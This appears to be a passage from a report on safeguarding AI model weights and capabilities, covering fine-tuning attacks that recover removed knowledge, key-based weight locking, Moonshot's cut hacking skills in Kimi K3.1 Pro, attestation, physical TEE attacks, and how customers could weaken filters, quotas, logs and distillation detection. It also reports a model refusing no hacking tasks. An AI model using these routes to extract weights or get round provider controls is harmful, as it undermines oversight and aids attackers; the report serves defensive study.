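| Biology questions | 65.4% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Hacking questions | 43.8% | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| Facts about authors, Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3% | 12.9% | 12.4% |
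| Facts about authors, Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| The same, when the defender had the attacker's exact data | 90.9% | 48.1% | 45.1% |

Sealing beat the best earlier method by less than a percentage point in the first three tests. In the two Qwen3.5-9B rows, sealing roughly halved what the attacker could extract when the defender had prepared with the same facts the attacker would use, but did not reduce it when the defender had only other facts about the same authors. The second case, shown in the fourth row, is more realistic because real attackers choose their own data.

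The attacks also ran for at most 150 steps, far fewer than in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks. In a smaller Qwen model, sealing reduced the slope of the chosen units by about 24% on forbidden material, so the units kept most of their capacity to learn. It also reduced the slope by about 11% on ordinary text, although the models that Li and colleagues checked could still learn harmless material.

### Keys that rearrange the weights

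*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* proposes publishing one set of weights that contains two models. Without a key, the weights run as an ordinary public model. The key lists which parts of the network, about 5% of the weights, to swap between layers. After the swaps, the same weights form a private model with extra abilities.

Rearranging a finished model would break it, so the developer must prepare for the swaps during training. The developer first trains both arrangements on public text, but updates the movable weights only when training the private arrangement. The public model therefore learns to rely on the other 95% of the weights. Training the private arrangement only on every twentieth step limits the extra computation in this stage to about 5%. The developer then trains the movable weights on private material, with a penalty for changing the public model's behaviour.

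In one test, the private model memorised all 400 invented biographies, and the public model could recite none. An attacker with half of the biographies then fine-tuned the public model on them. The model learned that half perfectly but revealed nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. A password in the prompt protects much less, since Greenblatt and colleagues could often unlock a password-locked model with a few examples.

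However, the comparison is not quite fair. Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked skills, such as programming, that a model can recover from a few examples. A few examples can't reveal an invented person's salary, because it doesn't follow from anyone else's. The researchers who used the key also hid a skill, Spanish, behind it, but anyone could teach the public model Spanish by training it on Spanish text. The key can therefore make a dangerous skill at most as hard to obtain as it is to teach to the public model.

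The key is also easy to copy because it is small. It would take about 13 kilobytes for the larger of the two models tested and 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion weights. Anyone who receives it can rearrange the weights and publish the private model. The developer can't then cancel the key, because it will always work on the old weights.

The two models had only 180 million and 650 million weights. The researchers tried three attacks and offer no proof of security. They could partly tell from the sizes of the weights which ones the key moves. This doesn't reveal where the key moves each weight, but a better attack might start from it.

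### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to remove dangerous material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with almost three trillion weights, before releasing the weights in November 2026. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company took cyber-related material out of the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming.

Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills, which allows a direct comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

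| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point lead it would have had without the cuts. Even if nobody could ever train the missing material back in, the cuts would withhold only the remaining 9.5 points.

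The model probably kept most of its skill because finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding the program. A developer can't remove that ability from a model it sells for coding. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model may have kept K3's knowledge of hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch and removed a narrower subject.

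Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts fit this aim, since they took the model from above DeepSeek's downloadable rival to below it, and Moonshot says the best closed models are stronger. But the aim is relative to existing models, so a company can meet it with every release while the hacking ability that anyone can download keeps growing.

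AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) independently measures how much ability was left by testing both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. The models performed about equally, though neither completed the hardest network. About five months after Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected partners, anyone could download a model that matched it on these tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

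### Running a model without being able to read it

Confidential computing is meant to keep a model's weights unreadable even to the owner of the machine they run on, whereas the methods described so far leave the weights readable and are meant to make them less useful to an attacker. It relies on trusted execution environments, the sealed areas that could also help customers check which model answered them. The processor encrypts the memory of a sealed area with a key that stays inside the chip, so the operating system and the machine's administrator can read only scrambled data.

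The provider also needs to know that the sealed area exists before it sends anything valuable there. Suppose a hospital wants to run a private model in its own server room. The hardware proves what it is running by a process called attestation:

1. The provider sends the hospital's machine a random number.
2. The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software loaded in the sealed area. That software creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one to itself.
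3. The chip signs the random number, the hash and the public key, using a signing key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The provider checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with its list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the provider uses the public key to encrypt the decryption key for the weights, and sends it.

Only the sealed software can open that message. The random number prevents the hospital from reusing an old statement after changing the software.

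Large models run on graphics chips, which need protection too. Nvidia added this protection to its data-centre chips with the H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that it slowed most typical language model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. Google has used this hardware to offer Gemini in customers' own data centres since 2025, including sites with no outside connection. The same hardware can protect weights on a provider's own servers from insiders.

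### Models on phones

Phones usually protect weights much less. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined 46,753 popular apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning. In 41% of these, the model was an unprotected file inside the app. The researchers used simple methods to recover models from 66% of the protected apps they attacked. A common weakness is that an app has to decrypt its model before running it, and the phone's owner can then copy the model from memory.

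Most phones have a sealed area, but manufacturers designed it for small jobs such as checking fingerprints and payments. It often has little memory and no access to the chips that run models quickly. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that running a whole network in such an area can make it up to 50 times slower. Developers have therefore tried sealing only the most sensitive layers and running the rest normally, but the same paper found that attackers could still steal models protected this way.

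A leak matters less for models that run on phones, because they are far less capable than the best hosted models. Google's Chrome browser downloads a version of Gemini Nano, a small model, to users' computers, and in 2024 people posted copies of its weights online. This gave attackers little, since stronger models were already free to download.

### Physical attacks on sealed hardware

The owner of a machine can open it, which a cloud customer normally can't do. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2025) showed that a circuit board costing about $50, placed between a processor and its memory, could defeat the memory protection of Intel and AMD server chips. The attack worked on an older type of memory, but within weeks *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al.) demonstrated a similar attack on newer machines with equipment costing less than $1,000.

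The *TEE.fail* attack exploits a shortcut in the memory encryption. If the processor writes the same data to the same memory location twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. Someone who watches the traffic between the processor and its memory can recognise these repeats and gradually work out what the processor is doing. *TEE.fail* used this to recover secret keys, including some of the keys that sign attestation statements.

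A stolen signing key is worse than a single leaked conversation because its holder can falsely certify that an ordinary computer is sealed. A provider that believes this will send the key that decrypts the weights. Chuang and colleagues showed that the problem extends to Nvidia's protected chips, which rely on the main processor for part of the proof. The manufacturer can revoke the signing key, but by then the customer may have a readable copy of the weights.

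Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia recommended controlling physical access to the machines. This is reasonable in a cloud data centre, where guards and cameras keep customers away from the hardware, but it works poorly in a customer's own server room, because the customer is the person the provider wants to keep out. A provider could lock the machine in a tamper-evident case, send its own staff to maintain it, or accept only customers it trusts, but each of these options takes away some of the independence that on-site customers pay for.

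Better memory encryption would help, but it can limit how much memory is protected. Intel's first sealed memory areas also checked that nobody had altered or replayed their contents, and they were limited to about 128 megabytes. Intel dropped the most demanding of these checks when it made the areas large enough for servers. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 7 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight, more than 50 times the original limit.

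### Hiding the weights with mathematics

Program obfuscation would remove the need to trust a chip. It scrambles a program so that people can run it but not understand how it works. If it worked perfectly, a provider could combine a model and its filter into one obfuscated program and let people download it. Users could prompt the model as they do through an API, but could not read or fine-tune its weights, or find and remove the filter.

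Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than its answers to queries do. They constructed programs that reveal a secret when given a working copy of their own code. Anyone who holds a scrambled version can run it on itself to get the secret, which someone limited to sending queries can't do. These programs are artificial, so the proof doesn't rule out protecting a language model this way.

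Cryptographers have since worked on a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) showed how to do this under assumptions that most cryptographers find believable. The scrambled version is guaranteed to reveal no more than any other program of that size with the same behaviour would, but this doesn't directly guarantee that the weights stay hidden.

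General-purpose obfuscation currently requires too much computation to protect a language model. Working versions have handled only tiny programs, such as one that checks whether an input matches a hidden number. A model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion arithmetic operations for each token, and obfuscation multiplies the computation needed for each operation by an enormous factor.

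Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, is closer to practical use. Hoscilowicz notes that it is still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary calculation and that researchers widely consider it impractical for large generative models. A customer who runs a model on encrypted weights also gets an encrypted answer, and the key that decrypts the answer would normally decrypt the weights too. The customer would therefore have to send every answer to the provider's server for decryption.

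### Hiding the weights does not limit their use

Sealing the weights does not by itself stop a customer from getting harmful answers. Attestation shows which software is running, including any filter the provider built in, but not whether the filter works well or the software has bugs. Each control that a provider applies on its own servers needs an equivalent inside the sealed area.

| Control | What the sealed machine needs | What can weaken it |
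|---|---|---|
| Filter | A classifier in the approved software | The customer delays an update that fixes a known jailbreak |
| Quota | A counter that survives a restart | The customer restores an old copy of the disk and resets the counter |
| Log | A record that the provider can read | The customer bought the machine to keep its prompts private |
| Withdrawal | A decryption key that expires | The machine has no trustworthy clock or outside connection |
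| Ban on fine-tuning | Software with no way to change the weights | The customer trains another model on the answers |

The connection to the provider matters most. If the machine has to request a new key every day, the provider can refuse one to a customer who breaks the rules, or to a machine whose filter is out of date. The customer then depends on the provider almost as much as with an API, and loses the model if the connection fails. A military base or a hospital that wants to keep working through a network failure may need a key that lasts for months, and the provider can't withdraw access during that time.

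Many customers choose confidential computing because it can hide their data from the provider, and logs could expose that data. The provider could keep prompts private by having the sealed software report only warnings, for example that a filter has blocked 50 requests about biological weapons in a day. But the provider would then have to judge the customer without seeing the requests.

Distillation is easier to hide when the model runs on a customer's hardware, because the provider can't see the requests. Anthropic detected distillation campaigns by comparing requests across thousands of accounts. A customer with a sealed machine could ask the model millions of questions without the provider noticing, unless the software reports usage. A quota could slow this down, but a customer that has paid for the hardware, such as a hospital, will expect to use it at full capacity.

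Obfuscation would leave even more gaps. An obfuscated program is a file, so a user can copy it, run it on many computers at once, and start a fresh copy whenever one reaches its question limit. A filter built into the program would still work in each copy, but enforcing a limit on the number of questions would require a sealed chip or a server to count them.
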